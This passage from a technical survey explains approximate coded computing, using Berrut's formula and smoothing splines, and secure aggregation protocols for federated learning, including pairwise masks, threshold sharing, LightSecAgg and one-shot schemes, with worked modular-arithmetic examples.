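Some of this loss is avoidable. Sharma, Borah and J. (2026) point out in *Basis Selection For Analog Coded Computing Under Differential Privacy Constraints* that the usual Lagrange polynomials satisfy more conditions than exact recovery requires. For example, the encoding curve must pass through the data, but its values at the points reserved for noise do not matter. They used this freedom to search for encoding functions with a smaller rounding error, while keeping a fixed limit on how strongly the colluders' observations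 can depend on the data. This substantially reduced the error at the same level of privacy.

### Berrut's formula has no recovery threshold

Berrut approximated coded computing replaces polynomials with a ratio of two sums. For values yᵢ at the points x₀ < x₁ < …, Berrut's formula is

r(x) = [y₀/(x − x₀) − y₁/(x − x₁) + y₂/(x − x₂) − …] / [1/(x − x₀) − 1/(x − x₁) + 1/(x − x₂) − …].

Near a given point, one term dominates both sums, so the curve passes through the value given there. The denominator is never zero between the points, however they are spaced. The coordinator uses the formula to mix the data blocks and again to combine the answers.

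Suppose the coordinator wants the sigmoid of 0.5 and 1.5, and places these numbers at the points 0.5 and 1.5. With only two points, Berrut's formula gives a straight line, here u(z) = z, so workers at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 store those same numbers. They return the sigmoids, 0.500, 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. To estimate the sigmoid of 1.5, the coordinator applies Berrut's formula to these answers, with weights −1/4, 3/4, 3/4 and −1/4, and gets 0.846, while the correct value is 0.818. If one worker is missing, the coordinator applies the formula to the other three answers and gets a result between 0.730 and 0.882, depending on which worker is missing.

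The coordinator doesn't need a fixed number of answers, and the approximation generally improves as more arrive. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali proved an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a fixed number of missing workers. The bound is loose, since with about 100 workers and one missing, it allows an error of 1.3 times the largest second derivative of the curve that the coordinator reconstructs. It also requires a continuous second derivative, which ReLU lacks because of its corner, so for many common networks the evidence comes from experiments.

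In one simulation, Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali evaluated random polynomials of degree 25 on 20 inputs with 500 workers. LCC would need 476 answers, while Berrut's formula gave usable approximations from fewer. Placing the workers at Chebyshev points instead of equally spaced ones reduced the average error about tenfold. They also trained LeNet, a small image classifier, with one of three workers missing and with two of five missing. Each worker computed a gradient on one mixed batch of images, with the labels mixed the same way. Training reached a given accuracy sooner than with copying, where each worker processed two or three batches, but copying eventually reached a slightly higher accuracy.

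*ApproxIFER* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to a service that runs a trained model on users' images. The service mixes K images into K + S inputs, runs the unmodified model on each and decodes the results from the fastest K answers. To tolerate one missing worker with eight images, it needs nine workers, while sending each image to two workers needs 16. An earlier method, ParM, trained a second network to predict the sum of several outputs from the sum of their inputs, and had to train a new one for every model. ApproxIFER avoids this training and was up to 58% more accurate than ParM with 12 images per group.

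It was still much less accurate than the original models. With one worker missing, the accuracy of five well-known networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, fell by 12% to 16%. Few services would accept that loss to save seven machines out of 16. *Multiple-Function Approximated Coded Computing* (2026) extends the approach to several functions of the same data, using one encoding for all of them, again with a bounded error.

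### Curves chosen to minimise the error

Berrut's formula was designed for general interpolation, not for this task. Moradi and colleagues instead started from what matters to the coordinator, the average squared difference between the recovered and true outputs. They showed that two errors bound this difference. The encoding curve may miss the data, and the decoding curve may miss the true outputs at the data points, where no worker has computed anything.

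The second error resembles a familiar problem in machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The usual remedy is to penalise complicated solutions. If worker i at point zᵢ returns yᵢ, the coordinator chooses the curve u that minimises

the average of (u(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ·∫ u″(z)² dz.

The integral measures how sharply the curve bends, and λ determines how heavily bending is penalized. The solution is a cubic smoothing spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join without a jump in value, slope or curvature. The encoding curve is a spline of the same kind, fitted to the data. The coordinator finds both by solving systems of linear equations, so neither requires training, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of points. As λ approaches zero, the spline approaches the curve that passes through every point with the least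 bending.

In the sigmoid example, a spline with λ = 0 through the four answers gives 0.8179 at 1.5. The correct value is 0.8176, and Berrut's formula gave 0.846. If any one answer is missing, the spline's error is at most 0.006.

For smooth functions, Moradi and colleagues proved that the average squared error falls at least as fast as S³/N³, where N is the number of workers and S is the number missing. Doubling N while S stays the same cuts the bound to an eighth. The worst case occurs when all the missing workers are neighbours and leave one wide gap in the curve. If each worker fails independently with probability 0.1, about 100 out of 1,000 will be missing, but the longest gap will typically be only about three workers wide. The error then approaches zero as N grows, even though S grows too. Machines that share a power supply don't fail independently, so the coordinator should avoid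 giving them neighbouring points.

The experiments used LeNet-5, with about 60,000 parameters, and ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 80 million. The splines had a smaller error and preserved more of the model's accuracy than Berrut's formula at nearly every number of missing workers. An earlier version of the work, *Coded Computing for Resilient Distributed Computing* (2024), gives average gains. With 100 workers for 20 images on LeNet-5, the error was 15% lower and the accuracy 2% higher. With 20 workers for eight images on ViT, the error was 9% lower and the accuracy 4% higher.

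Moradi and colleagues also compared the splines with LCC on a polynomial of degree 3, with five inputs and 20 workers. LCC was exact when at least 13 workers returned results, while the splines had a squared error of about 0.001. With fewer than 13 results, LCC's error rose sharply, but the splines remained accurate.

Neural networks pose a further difficulty because a mixture of several photos may not resemble anything in the training data. Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Manifold-Aware General Coded Computing for Straggler-Resilient Distributed Computing*, reduced this problem by placing similar inputs next to each other on the encoding curve. For example, a curve through the inputs 1, 9, 2 and 8 in that order must cover a distance of at least 21, but the order 1, 2, 8, 9 reduces this to 8. Finding the best order for many images is a version of the travelling salesman problem, so they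 used a fast method that repeatedly improves an initial order. This consistently lowered the error, both on LeNet-5 with 60 images and 100 workers and on a polynomial of degree 8 with 12 inputs and 31 workers, for which LCC would need 89 answers.

As these papers use them, Berrut's formula and the splines do not mix random blocks into the data, so they give up secrecy as well as exactness to handle almost any function. Since nothing is hidden, plain copying is a natural alternative, but Moradi and colleagues used only Berrut's formula and LCC as baselines. With 100 workers and 20 images, a coordinator could send each image to five workers. If 40 random workers failed, each image would have less than a 1% chance of losing all five copies, and the results for images with a surviving copy would be exact. The splines have a clearer advantage when there are too few workers for several copies,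 or when the failures hit every copy of the same image. The experiments ran on a single graphics processor with simulated failures, so they measured accuracy but not the time a real cluster would save.

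## Adding up client updates with masks and shared keys

A server in federated learning needs only the sum of its clients' updates, and adding shares does not raise the degree of the polynomial. This avoids the trouble that coded computing has with products and activation functions. However, the updates are so long that secret-sharing them would require phones to send each other far too much data.

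In secure aggregation, each of N clients holds a vector of integers. The server learns the sum of the vectors of the clients that did not drop out, and the clients learn nothing. Clients that collude with the server can subtract their own vectors from the total, so a protocol can at best ensure that the colluders learn only the sum of the other clients' vectors. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, prove this with a simulator, a program that takes that sum and the colluders' own inputs and produces a fake record of the protocol's messages. No feasible computation can tell the fake record from a real one, so the real messages give the server no usable information beyond the sum.

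The server can also compute a weighted average from a sum. Each client multiplies its average gradient by its number of examples and appends that number to the result. Two clients with 10 and 30 examples and average gradients of 2 and 6 would contribute (20, 10) and (180, 30). The server obtains only the sum, (200, 40), and divides 200 by 40 to get 5.

### Why clients don't share whole updates

The clients could split every entry of their updates with Shamir's scheme. Each client would then add up the shares it received and send the result to the server, which would interpolate the total. But each share is as long as the update. With 1,024 clients and 2²⁰ entries (about a million) of 26 bits each, one share is 3.4 MB, and a client would have to upload 1,023 of them, or 3.5 GB. At 1 MB/s, that takes almost an hour, and the client would have to download just as much.

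Packed sharing considerably reduces the amount of data each client sends and receives. If up to 341 clients may collude and another 341 may drop out, each polynomial has room for 342 entries, and a client sends about 10 MB and receives the same amount, which is still three times the length of the update in each direction. Bitzer, Egger and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption*: unconditional masking needs randomness as long as the input, so resisting collusion adds overhead for every entry. If the clients instead expand short secrets into long masks, that overhead applies only to the short secrets.

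In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, each client uploads its masked update once and secret-shares only two short keys. For the same 1,024 clients, this takes about 3.6 MB per client in total.

### Masks that cancel

In their 2016 paper, Bonawitz and colleagues built the protocol in steps, starting with a simple version in which no clients drop out. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its input, and the other subtracts it from its own.

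Suppose three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and calculate modulo 32. The mask is 5 for clients 1 and 2, 11 for clients 1 and 3, and 20 for clients 2 and 3. The uploads are

client 1: 4 + 5 + 11 = 20

client 2: 7 − 5 + 20 = 22

client 3: 9 − 11 − 20 = −22, which is 10 modulo 32.

The masked updates add up to 52, or 20 modulo 32, which is the correct total. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel.

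The server cannot learn anything else from the three uploads. Any three inputs that sum to 20 modulo 32, such as 0, 0 and 20, would produce these uploads with exactly 32 of the 32,768 possible mask combinations. Since all combinations are equally likely, each such set of inputs is equally likely to produce these uploads.

### Recovering a missing client's masks

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on the masks but before uploading. The other two uploads add up to 42, which includes the masks 11 and 20 that client 3's upload would have cancelled. The server has to find out what these masks were and subtract them to get 11, the sum of the updates 4 and 7.

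The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the leftover masks, which they know. But one of these clients might drop out before answering, leaving its own masks in the total, and the server would then need another round of questions. In the worst case, there are as many rounds as clients. An earlier protocol by Ács and Castelluccia relied on the surviving clients in this way. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, it could not continue if anyone else dropped out during the recovery, and each survivor's answer was as long as its update.

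Threshold sharing avoids the extra rounds. Before uploading, each client uses Shamir's scheme to split its masks into shares for all clients. The scheme works modulo a prime, such as 37. With a threshold of two, client 3 might hide its mask 11 in the polynomial 11 + 6x and give clients 1 and 2 the shares 17 and 23. If client 3 drops out, the server collects these shares and computes 2·17 − 23 = 11. The server can recover the mask whichever other clients drop out, as long as enough shareholders remain to reach the threshold.

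This repair can expose a client's input. If client 3 was only slow, its upload of 10 may arrive after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can then compute 10 + 11 + 20 = 41, which is 9 modulo 32, and 9 is client 3's input. This can happen by accident even when the server follows every rule. A dishonest server can also cause it deliberately by keeping the upload and reporting that client 3 has dropped out.

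### The second mask

To close this gap, each client adds a personal mask that it chooses alone, and distributes shares of this mask along with its other shares. Adding personal masks of 3, 14 and 25 modulo 32 changes the uploads from 20, 22 and 10 to 23, 4 and 3.

After the uploads, the server classifies each client as present or missing. It then asks the other clients for shares of each present client's personal mask and of each missing client's pairwise masks. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client.

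If all three uploads arrive, the server adds them to get 30 and subtracts the personal masks, which total 42. The result is −12, or 20 modulo 32. If client 3 is missing, the server adds 23 and 4, subtracts the personal masks 3 and 14, and then subtracts the pairwise masks 11 and 20. That gives 27 − 17 − 31 = −21, which is 11 modulo 32, as before.

If client 3's upload of 3 now arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get 3 + 31 = 34, or 2 modulo 32. This is the input 9 plus the personal mask 25, modulo 32, and as far as the server can tell, the input could still be any number from 0 to 31. The server has to discard the late upload, so the training round loses that client's contribution.

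### Short keys in place of long masks

So far every mask is as long as the update, and sharing the masks takes more communication than sharing the update would have. Two changes reduce the amount clients have to share. The first is to generate each mask from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator, so clients need to agree on and share only the seeds.

The second is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two clients agree on a seed even though the server carries all their messages. In a small example, the public numbers are 17 and 3. Client 1 picks the secret number 4 and publishes 3⁴ = 81, which is 13 modulo 17. Client 2 picks 7 and publishes 3⁷, which is 11 modulo 17. Client 1 then raises 11 to the power 4, and client 2 raises 13 to the power 7. Both get 4, because both have computed 3²⁸ modulo 17. Someone who sees only 13 and 11 would have to find one of the secret exponents or another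 way to compute the result. This is easy modulo 17, but nobody has published a feasible method for well-chosen groups of numbers with hundreds of digits.

Modern systems usually replace powers with points on an elliptic curve, which allows shorter keys. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* describes this variant in a 2025 protocol. Each client multiplies a public point G by its secret number and publishes the result. Two clients with secrets a and b can then both compute ab·G.

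Key exchange also makes masks easier to recover. A client has a different seed for each of the N − 1 others, but it derives them all from its one secret key and the others' public keys, so it only has to secret-share that key. If the client drops out, the server rebuilds the key, combines it with the public keys it already has, and expands the resulting seeds into all the missing masks.

Each client creates two key pairs, one for the masks and one for encrypting the shares it sends through the server. With a single pair, a server that rebuilt a missing client's key could also decrypt the shares of that client's personal seed, and the second mask would no longer protect a late upload.

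The complete protocol has five rounds.

| Round | Each client sends | The server then |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Two signed public keys | Passes all public keys to all clients |
| Shares | Encrypted shares of its mask key and personal seed, one of each per client | Delivers them |
| Upload | Its update with all masks added | Announces whose uploads arrived |
| Consistency | Its signature on that list | Passes on the signatures |
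| Unmasking | A share of the personal seed of each client on the list, and of the mask key of each client missing from it | Rebuilds the seeds and keys and removes the masks |

A client causes a lot of extra work if it distributes its shares and then fails to upload its update. If it drops out before sending its shares, the other clients leave it out when they compute their masks, so no extra work is needed.

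### How high the threshold must be

Let the threshold t be the number of shares needed to recover a key. The server can finish as long as at least t clients remain, so the protocol tolerates up to S = N − t missing clients. Lowering t allows more clients to drop out, but makes it easier for a dishonest server to collect both kinds of share about the same client.

A server that follows the protocol asks everyone for the same kind of share, so it could get the other kind only from clients that collude with it. Privacy then requires only that fewer than t clients do so. Clients that collude without the server learn nothing at any threshold, because they never see the uploads.

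A server that lies can tell some clients that its victim has dropped out and others that it has not. Suppose C clients collude with it. Each of the N − C honest clients reveals at most one share about the victim, either of its mask key or of its personal seed. Each colluder holds one share of both. The server can therefore gather at most

(N − C) + 2C = N + C

shares, and it needs t of each kind, or 2t in total. To rule this out, 2t must be greater than N + C.

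With ten clients and two colluders, the threshold must be at least 7. At t = 6, the server could tell four honest clients that the victim is present and the other four that the victim is missing. With the colluders' shares, the server would then have six shares of each kind, which meets the threshold.

Bonawitz and colleagues' security theorem for dishonest servers has the same condition. Since S = N − t, this condition is equivalent to C + 2S < N, so each additional missing client reduces the number of colluders the protocol can withstand by two. With 1,000 clients and no colluders, t = 501 is enough, and up to 499 clients can go missing. With t = 667, the protocol withstands 333 colluders and 333 missing clients, and the sum always includes updates from at least 334 honest clients.

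### Making the server tell everyone the same story

The count covers only an attack on one victim's two secrets. A server that gives different clients different lists can also manage without the victim's own key if it can get everyone else's, because it can rebuild the mask between two clients from either client's key.

With 1,000 honest clients and t = 501, the server can recover the sum of just four updates by sending clients different lists of who is present. Every list includes the four clients, so the server learns their personal seeds. It also needs 501 shares of the mask key of each of the other 996 clients, or 498,996 shares in all. Clients refuse to answer if their list has fewer than 501 names, but each will accept a list with 499 clients missing. By varying which clients are missing, the server can collect up to 1,000 × 499 = 499,000 shares, which is enough. To each client, its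 update still appears to be part of a sum of at least 501.

The consistency round prevents this. Each client signs the list it received and reveals its shares only after seeing t valid signatures on the same list. An honest client signs only one list, but a colluder may sign several, so two different lists can collect at most N + C signatures in total. For clients to act on both lists, the total would have to be at least 2t. The condition that protects a single victim's keys, 2t > N + C, therefore also ensures that all honest clients who reveal shares use the same list.

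The shorter 2016 paper had no such round and needed higher thresholds. Bonawitz and colleagues set the threshold at N/2 for a server that follows the rules, 2N/3 for one that lies about who has dropped out, and 4N/5 for one that can also read the memory of some clients. Because of the added round, the 2017 version needs only slightly more than N/2 against a lying server with no colluding clients, and slightly more than 2N/3 if just under a third of the clients collude with it.

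Signatures only help if clients know whose signatures they are checking. The 2017 protocol therefore relies on a public-key registry, where each client records a key under its own identity and nobody can register a key for someone else. Without the registry, a server could invent every participant except one real client. That client would agree on masks with 999 clients that do not exist and send them shares of its keys, and the server would remove every mask. But the registry can't show who controls the registered phones. Any that the server's operator owns count towards the C colluders.

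Bonawitz and colleagues mention the alternative of trusting the server only for its first message, when it passes on the public keys. If it does this honestly, the clients then have encrypted and authenticated connections to each other, so the server can withhold later messages but not read or alter them. In 2016, they had accepted this weaker assumption because phones often have no way of authenticating each other. They argued that the code for this step is short enough for outsiders to audit, and that a third party or a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it runs) could carry it out instead.

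Masks and shared keys do not guarantee a correct total, because a dishonest client can upload values outside the agreed range or distribute inconsistent shares. Bonawitz and colleagues left both problems to later work.

### Traffic and running time

Over the whole protocol, a client sends or receives 2N public keys, 4N − 4 encrypted shares and N shares for unmasking. At 256 bits each, these take up 0.23 MB per client when N = 1,024, compared with 3.4 MB for a masked update of 2²⁰ entries. Together, they come to 1.73 times the traffic of an unmasked upload.

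The factor depends on the length of the update relative to the number of clients. For 2¹⁴ clients (16,384) and 2²⁴ entries (about 17 million), the factor is 1.98. With only 2²⁰ entries, it rises to 3.62, because the keys and shares take up almost as much space as the masked update. These figures leave out the signatures and the consistency round, which would add a little.

Missing clients hardly affect the traffic, but they slow the server considerably. The table shows the server's running times in a 2017 prototype for updates of 100,000 entries, excluding network delays. The missing clients dropped out at the worst moment, after sharing their keys but before uploading.

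| Clients missing | Server, 500 clients | Server, 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 4.9 s |
| 10% | 62 s | 181 s |
| 30% | 143 s | 414 s |

If everyone uploads, the server expands one personal seed per client. For each missing client, it also expands a separate seed for every client that remains. With 1,000 clients, these extra seeds produce 100 · 900 = 90,000 long vectors when 10% of clients are missing and 300 · 700 = 210,000 when 30% are. Both the number of extra vectors and the running time are 2.3 times as large at 30% as at 10%.

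Interpolation contributes very little to these times. The same clients send shares of all the keys, so the server computes the Lagrange coefficients once and uses them for every key. This reduces the work for N keys from order N³ to N².

The clients needed 0.8 seconds with 500 participants and 1.7 seconds with 1,000, regardless of how many dropped out. In a test across distant data centres, a full run with 1,000 clients took 28 seconds, with fewer than 1% of the clients failing.

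The prototype used a single processor thread, but the server could spread the expansions over many. The work grows in proportion to the length of the update, so at a million entries the slowest case in the table would take more than an hour on one thread. Increasing the number of clients from 1,000 to 10,000 would require about a hundred times as many expansions.

### A few neighbours instead of everyone

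The protocol scales poorly to large groups because every client exchanges masks and shares with every other. Bonawitz and colleagues already suspected that each client could exchange them with only a subset of the others, provided that the clients did not split into separate clusters. If clients 1 and 2 share a mask, and clients 3 and 4 share another, but no mask links the two pairs, the server can add the first two uploads and learn the sum of those two clients' inputs.

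Missing clients can create such clusters. Suppose four clients form a chain, and each shares masks only with its neighbours. If client 2 drops out, the server rebuilds client 2's masks, including the one it shared with client 1. The server also learns client 1's personal mask, because client 1 is present, so it can remove both masks and recover client 1's input. A dishonest server that knows the chain could cause this by falsely reporting client 2 as missing.

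Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, showed that each client needs only a number of neighbours proportional to the logarithm of N, the total number of clients. Each client exchanges masks and shares of its keys only with these neighbours. Every neighbourhood needs enough surviving members to rebuild the keys, but too few colluders to do so themselves. The neighbourhoods must also overlap enough to keep the remaining honest clients connected. Small neighbourhoods are risky because, by chance, one may contain far more colluders or missing clients than average.

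With 10,000 clients, each needs to communicate with only 300 others, or 3%. The protocol then withstands 5% of clients colluding with the server and another 5% dropping out. It guarantees that each client's update reaches the server only in a sum with at least 5,000 others. If the keys and shares are as long as in the 2017 protocol, a client exchanges about 0.07 MB of them instead of 2.2 MB. The server also does less work because it rebuilds at most 300 masks for a missing client instead of several thousand.

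The saving is even larger if the server follows the rules. Bell and colleagues' protocol can then handle a billion clients with the same computation and communication per client that the earlier protocol needed for a thousand.

### If someone breaks the key agreement later

Shamir's scheme protects the shared keys unconditionally, but the masks and the encryption of the shares both depend on the key agreement.

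If a server keeps a record of a training round and someone years later finds a way to compute secret keys from public ones, the server can recompute all the pairwise masks. It already has the personal seeds of the clients it counted as present, since it rebuilt them to get the sum, so it can unmask each of those clients' updates. The threshold gives no protection because the server needs no more shares.

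The 2016 paper describes the protocol as forward secret, meaning that someone who breaks into the server after the key exchange gains nothing, even with a full log of the messages. This holds only while the key agreement remains secure. Signatures forged years later are less of a concern, because they cannot change what clients revealed in a finished round.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) points out that a large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman key exchange with Shor's algorithm. The December 2026 joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI reports newly found weaknesses but names no algorithm, so it does not show whether they affect the key agreement in any particular aggregation protocol. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not extend to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the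 US standards institute. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Switching to post-quantum cryptography protects future training rounds but not uploads that someone has already recorded.

Replacing the key agreement does not change how the masks are added and removed. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) uses post-quantum keys and signatures, and adds a few assisting nodes between the clients and the server. Each client agrees on a secret with every assisting node and derives its masks from these secrets. The assisting nodes add up the masks of the participating clients and send only the totals to the server, which subtracts them from the sum of the masked updates. Clients no longer need keys for each other, but at least one assisting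 node must not collude with the server. Clients can also prepare the masks for many rounds in advance.

In a protocol by Bitzer and colleagues, each client encrypts its update with a short key, and the sum of the encrypted updates can be decrypted with the sum of the keys. A committee of clients uses packed secret sharing to give the server only the sum of the keys, so the server can decrypt the total but no individual update. Earlier protocols of this kind relied on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Their protocol relies instead on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random linear code, so a breakthrough against lattices would not break every available scheme. When many clients may collude, it needs less communication than secret-sharing the updates directly. It assumes that the server follows the protocol, and reusing the keys over many rounds requires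 the same clients to take part each time, which is more realistic for a group of hospitals than for phones.

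## Secure aggregation with fewer rounds

With pairwise masks, clients have to stay online for five rounds of communication, and the server has to rebuild the masks of missing clients one client at a time. *LightSecAgg* (He and colleagues, 2021) timed this process with 200 clients training a small image classifier. When half of the clients dropped out, a training round took 2,216 seconds, and the server spent 2,087 of them removing masks.

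To recover the total, however, the server needs only the sum of the masks on the uploads that arrived. Adding shares of the masks gives shares of their sum, so the clients can do most of the computation for that sum.

### One mask per client

In LightSecAgg, each client independently draws one random mask of the same length as its update. At the end, the server needs answers from U clients. U must be larger than T, the number of colluding clients, and at most N − S, the number of clients certain to remain.

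Each client cuts its mask into U − T pieces and adds T random pieces of the same length. As in Lagrange coded computing, it treats these U pieces as values of one polynomial of degree at most U − 1, and sends each of the N clients a share, which is the polynomial's value at another point. It then uploads its update plus the mask. The server sends out a list of the clients whose uploads arrived. Each client on the list that is still online adds up the shares it holds from everyone on the list and returns the sum. Any U of these sums determine the sum of the masks, which the server subtracts from the sum of the uploads.

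Suppose four clients calculate modulo 17, with U = 3 and T = 1. Each update has two entries, so each mask has two pieces of one number each. Each client places these pieces at the points 0 and −1 and the random piece at −2, and client i receives the polynomial's value at i. Client 1 has the mask pieces 3 and 10 and the random piece 6, so its polynomial's value at 1 is 3·3 − 3·10 + 6 = −15, which is 2 modulo 17. Client 4 also distributes shares of its mask but loses its connection before uploading, so it is not in the table.

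| Mask of | Mask pieces | Random piece | Share for client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3, 10 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 8, 1 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Client 3 | 15, 4 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Sum | 9, 15 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

The updates of the first three clients are (4, 1), (7, 2) and (3, 5). With the masks added, they become (7, 11), (15, 3) and (1, 9), which add up to (6, 6) modulo 17. Clients 1, 2 and 3 then return 2, 11 and 2. Multiplying these values by the Lagrange coefficients for the point 0, which are 3, −3 and 1, and adding the results gives −25, or 9 modulo 17. The coefficients for the point −1 are 6, −8 and 3, which give −70, or 15. The sum of the masks is therefore (9, 15), and subtracting it from (6, 6) leaves (14, 8), the sum of the three updates.

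If client 4's upload arrives late, it is still hidden by a mask that the server has not recovered, so clients don't need a second mask. But each client must answer for only one list of clients. If the server got answers for clients 1 to 3 and then for all four, it could recover both sums of masks and subtract one from the other to get client 4's mask. LightSecAgg assumes that the server follows the protocol and doesn't do this.

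### What LightSecAgg costs

Each share is 1/(U − T) as long as the update, so a client sends about N/(U − T) times the length of its update before it uploads the update. Sharing the updates themselves with packed sharing would take as much traffic, but masks do not depend on the data, so clients can exchange their shares while they train.

So and colleagues compared LightSecAgg with the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues and with the version by Bell and colleagues in which each client has only a few neighbours. The table shows the time for one training round with 200 clients, T = 100 and a model of 1.2 million parameters. In all three protocols, the clients prepared their masks during training.

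| Clients missing | Masks with all clients | Masks with a few neighbours | LightSecAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,030 s | 464 s | 123 s |
| 30% | 1,614 s | 521 s | 127 s |
| 50% | 2,199 s | 582 s | 283 s |

LightSecAgg was 12.7 and 4.1 times faster than the other two with 30% of clients missing, but only 7.8 and 2.1 times faster with half of them missing. With half missing, U can exceed T by only one, so each share is as long as the whole mask, and the preparation phase took 197 seconds instead of 75. LightSecAgg was also only 3.4 and 1.7 times faster for an image classifier with 5.3 million parameters, because training took most of the time.

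LightSecAgg also works when clients train at different speeds and the server updates the model whenever it has collected enough updates. Pairwise masks fail in this setting because the updates of two clients that share a mask may be in different batches. With LightSecAgg, clients label their shares with the training round and add up the ones the server's current batch requires.

### The least possible communication

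*Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Zhao and Sun, 2021) proves the minimum amount clients must send for unconditional secrecy. A single round of messages is not enough. If client 3 might drop out, the uploads of clients 1 and 2 must be enough to reveal the sum of their updates. But if client 3's upload arrives, the server can compute the sum with and without it, then subtract to get client 3's update. So someone has to send another message after the server has fixed the list of uploads to include.

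Zhao and Sun considered two-round protocols in which at least U clients respond in each round. For every entry of the sum, each client must send at least one number in the first round and at least 1/(U − T) of a number in the second. No protocol works if U is at most T.

The minimum for the first round holds because a client may disappear right after uploading. Nobody else knows its update, so the upload has to contain all the information in that update.

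For the second round, suppose that T clients collude with the server. They can compute the answers they would give for any list, including lists the server never announced. These T answers, together with the uploads, must reveal nothing about the sum for such a list, or the server could compare it with the real total. So when the server does announce that list and U clients answer, the other U − T answers must supply all the information still needed to recover the sum. For a sum with L entries, each of those answers must contain at least L/(U − T) numbers on average.

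If U is at most T, the colluders can produce enough answers by themselves. Suppose that U = T = 2, all four clients upload, and clients 1 and 2 collude with the server. They should learn only the sum of the other two updates. But two answers unlock the sum for clients 1, 2 and 3, and the colluders can compute both, so they can subtract their own updates to get client 3's.

In the LightSecAgg example, each client uploaded two numbers and later returned one, which is the minimum for an update with two entries. Zhao and Sun's own protocol reaches the minimum too, but it needs a trusted party to prepare separate randomness for every possible list of remaining clients. With 20 clients, of whom at least 14 remain, there are 60,460 such lists. LightSecAgg needs no trusted party, and its one set of shares works for every list.

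The proof assumes that every possible update is equally likely. If the server knows that only certain values can occur, clients can sometimes send less.

### Adapting to the number of missing clients

LightSecAgg fixes U in advance, so a server that prepares for many missing clients gets long answers even when everyone responds. In October 2026, Zhu, Wan and Caire removed this inefficiency in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*. After the uploads, the clients in their protocol together send (N − S)/(N − T − S) numbers per entry of the sum, where S is the number of clients that actually fail to answer at that stage. With five clients and T = 2, this is 5/3 if everyone answers, 2 if one client is missing and 3 if two are. LightSecAgg with U = 3 needs 3 in every case.

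The saving comes from encoding parts of each mask more than once. In the five-client example, each mask has six entries. Each client encodes entries 1 to 3 in one polynomial of degree 4 and entries 4 to 6 in another, each with two random coefficients. If all five clients answer, their values determine both polynomials of the summed mask.

Each client also puts entries 3 and 6 into an extra polynomial of degree 3. If one client is missing, the other four send their values of this polynomial as well, and the server recovers entries 3 and 6 of the summed mask. It subtracts those two terms from the original polynomials, which lowers their degree to 3, so four values are enough. Three more polynomials, of degree 2, cover the case of two missing clients in the same way.

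Zhu and colleagues proved that this is the least possible traffic at this stage in almost all cases. They also showed that clients cannot skip the stage even when every upload arrives, because they must choose their masks before they know whether anyone will drop out. In their model, unlike Zhao and Sun's, a client that missed the upload can return and help remove the masks.

The flexibility requires a lot of communication during preparation, because each client sends every other client a share as long as its update. With 200 clients, each one sends 199 times the length of its update, compared with about five times for LightSecAgg with T = 100 and U = 140. A protocol that must tolerate any number of missing clients up to N − T − 1 can reduce this communication by at most half.

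*Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (Meel, Ulukus and Tamo, October 2026) lets clients round their updates to different precisions, for example because some have slower connections. Shamir's scheme requires all clients to use the same field. An earlier method grouped clients by precision, but it revealed partial sums for each group, and sometimes part of a single client's update. The new method avoids these leaks with a form of secret sharing whose weights are whole numbers, so the same weights work at every precision. The server learns only the overall sum, provided that N is at least S + T + 1.

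The requirement that more than T clients remain also applies when clients reach the server through relays, such as local base stations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* that unconditional secrecy is possible in this setting if and only if the number of clients guaranteed to remain exceeds T.

### Clients that send only one message

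The message that must follow the uploads can come from someone other than the clients who uploaded. In several newer protocols, most clients send one message and leave, and a small committee of other clients helps the server recover the sum.

Flamingo, published in 2023, was an early version of this idea. A random group of its clients, called decryptors, helps the server remove the masks. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) compares the number of rounds, apparently counting messages to and from the server separately. By that count, the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues takes ten rounds when the server may lie. Flamingo takes five per training step after a ten-round setup, but its decryptors have to store data from one step to the next.

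OPA, short for one-shot private aggregation, needs no such setup, and its committee can change at every step. It uses a generator that turns short keys into long masks so that the sum of the keys produces the sum of the masks. In a toy version, the key k produces the mask (3k, 8k, 5k) modulo 17. The keys 4 and 6 then produce (12, 15, 3) and (1, 14, 13). These masks add up to (13, 12, 16), which is also the mask for the key 10.

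Each client sends its masked update to the server and secret-shares only the key among the committee. If the two clients use the polynomials 4 + 2x and 6 + 5x modulo 17, three committee members receive 6, 8 and 10 from one client and 11, 16 and 4 from the other. Each member adds its two shares, and the three send the server 0, 7 and 14 respectively. From the first two results, the server computes the sum of the keys as 2·0 − 7 = −7, or 10 modulo 17. It expands this sum into the sum of the masks, which it subtracts from the sum of the uploads.

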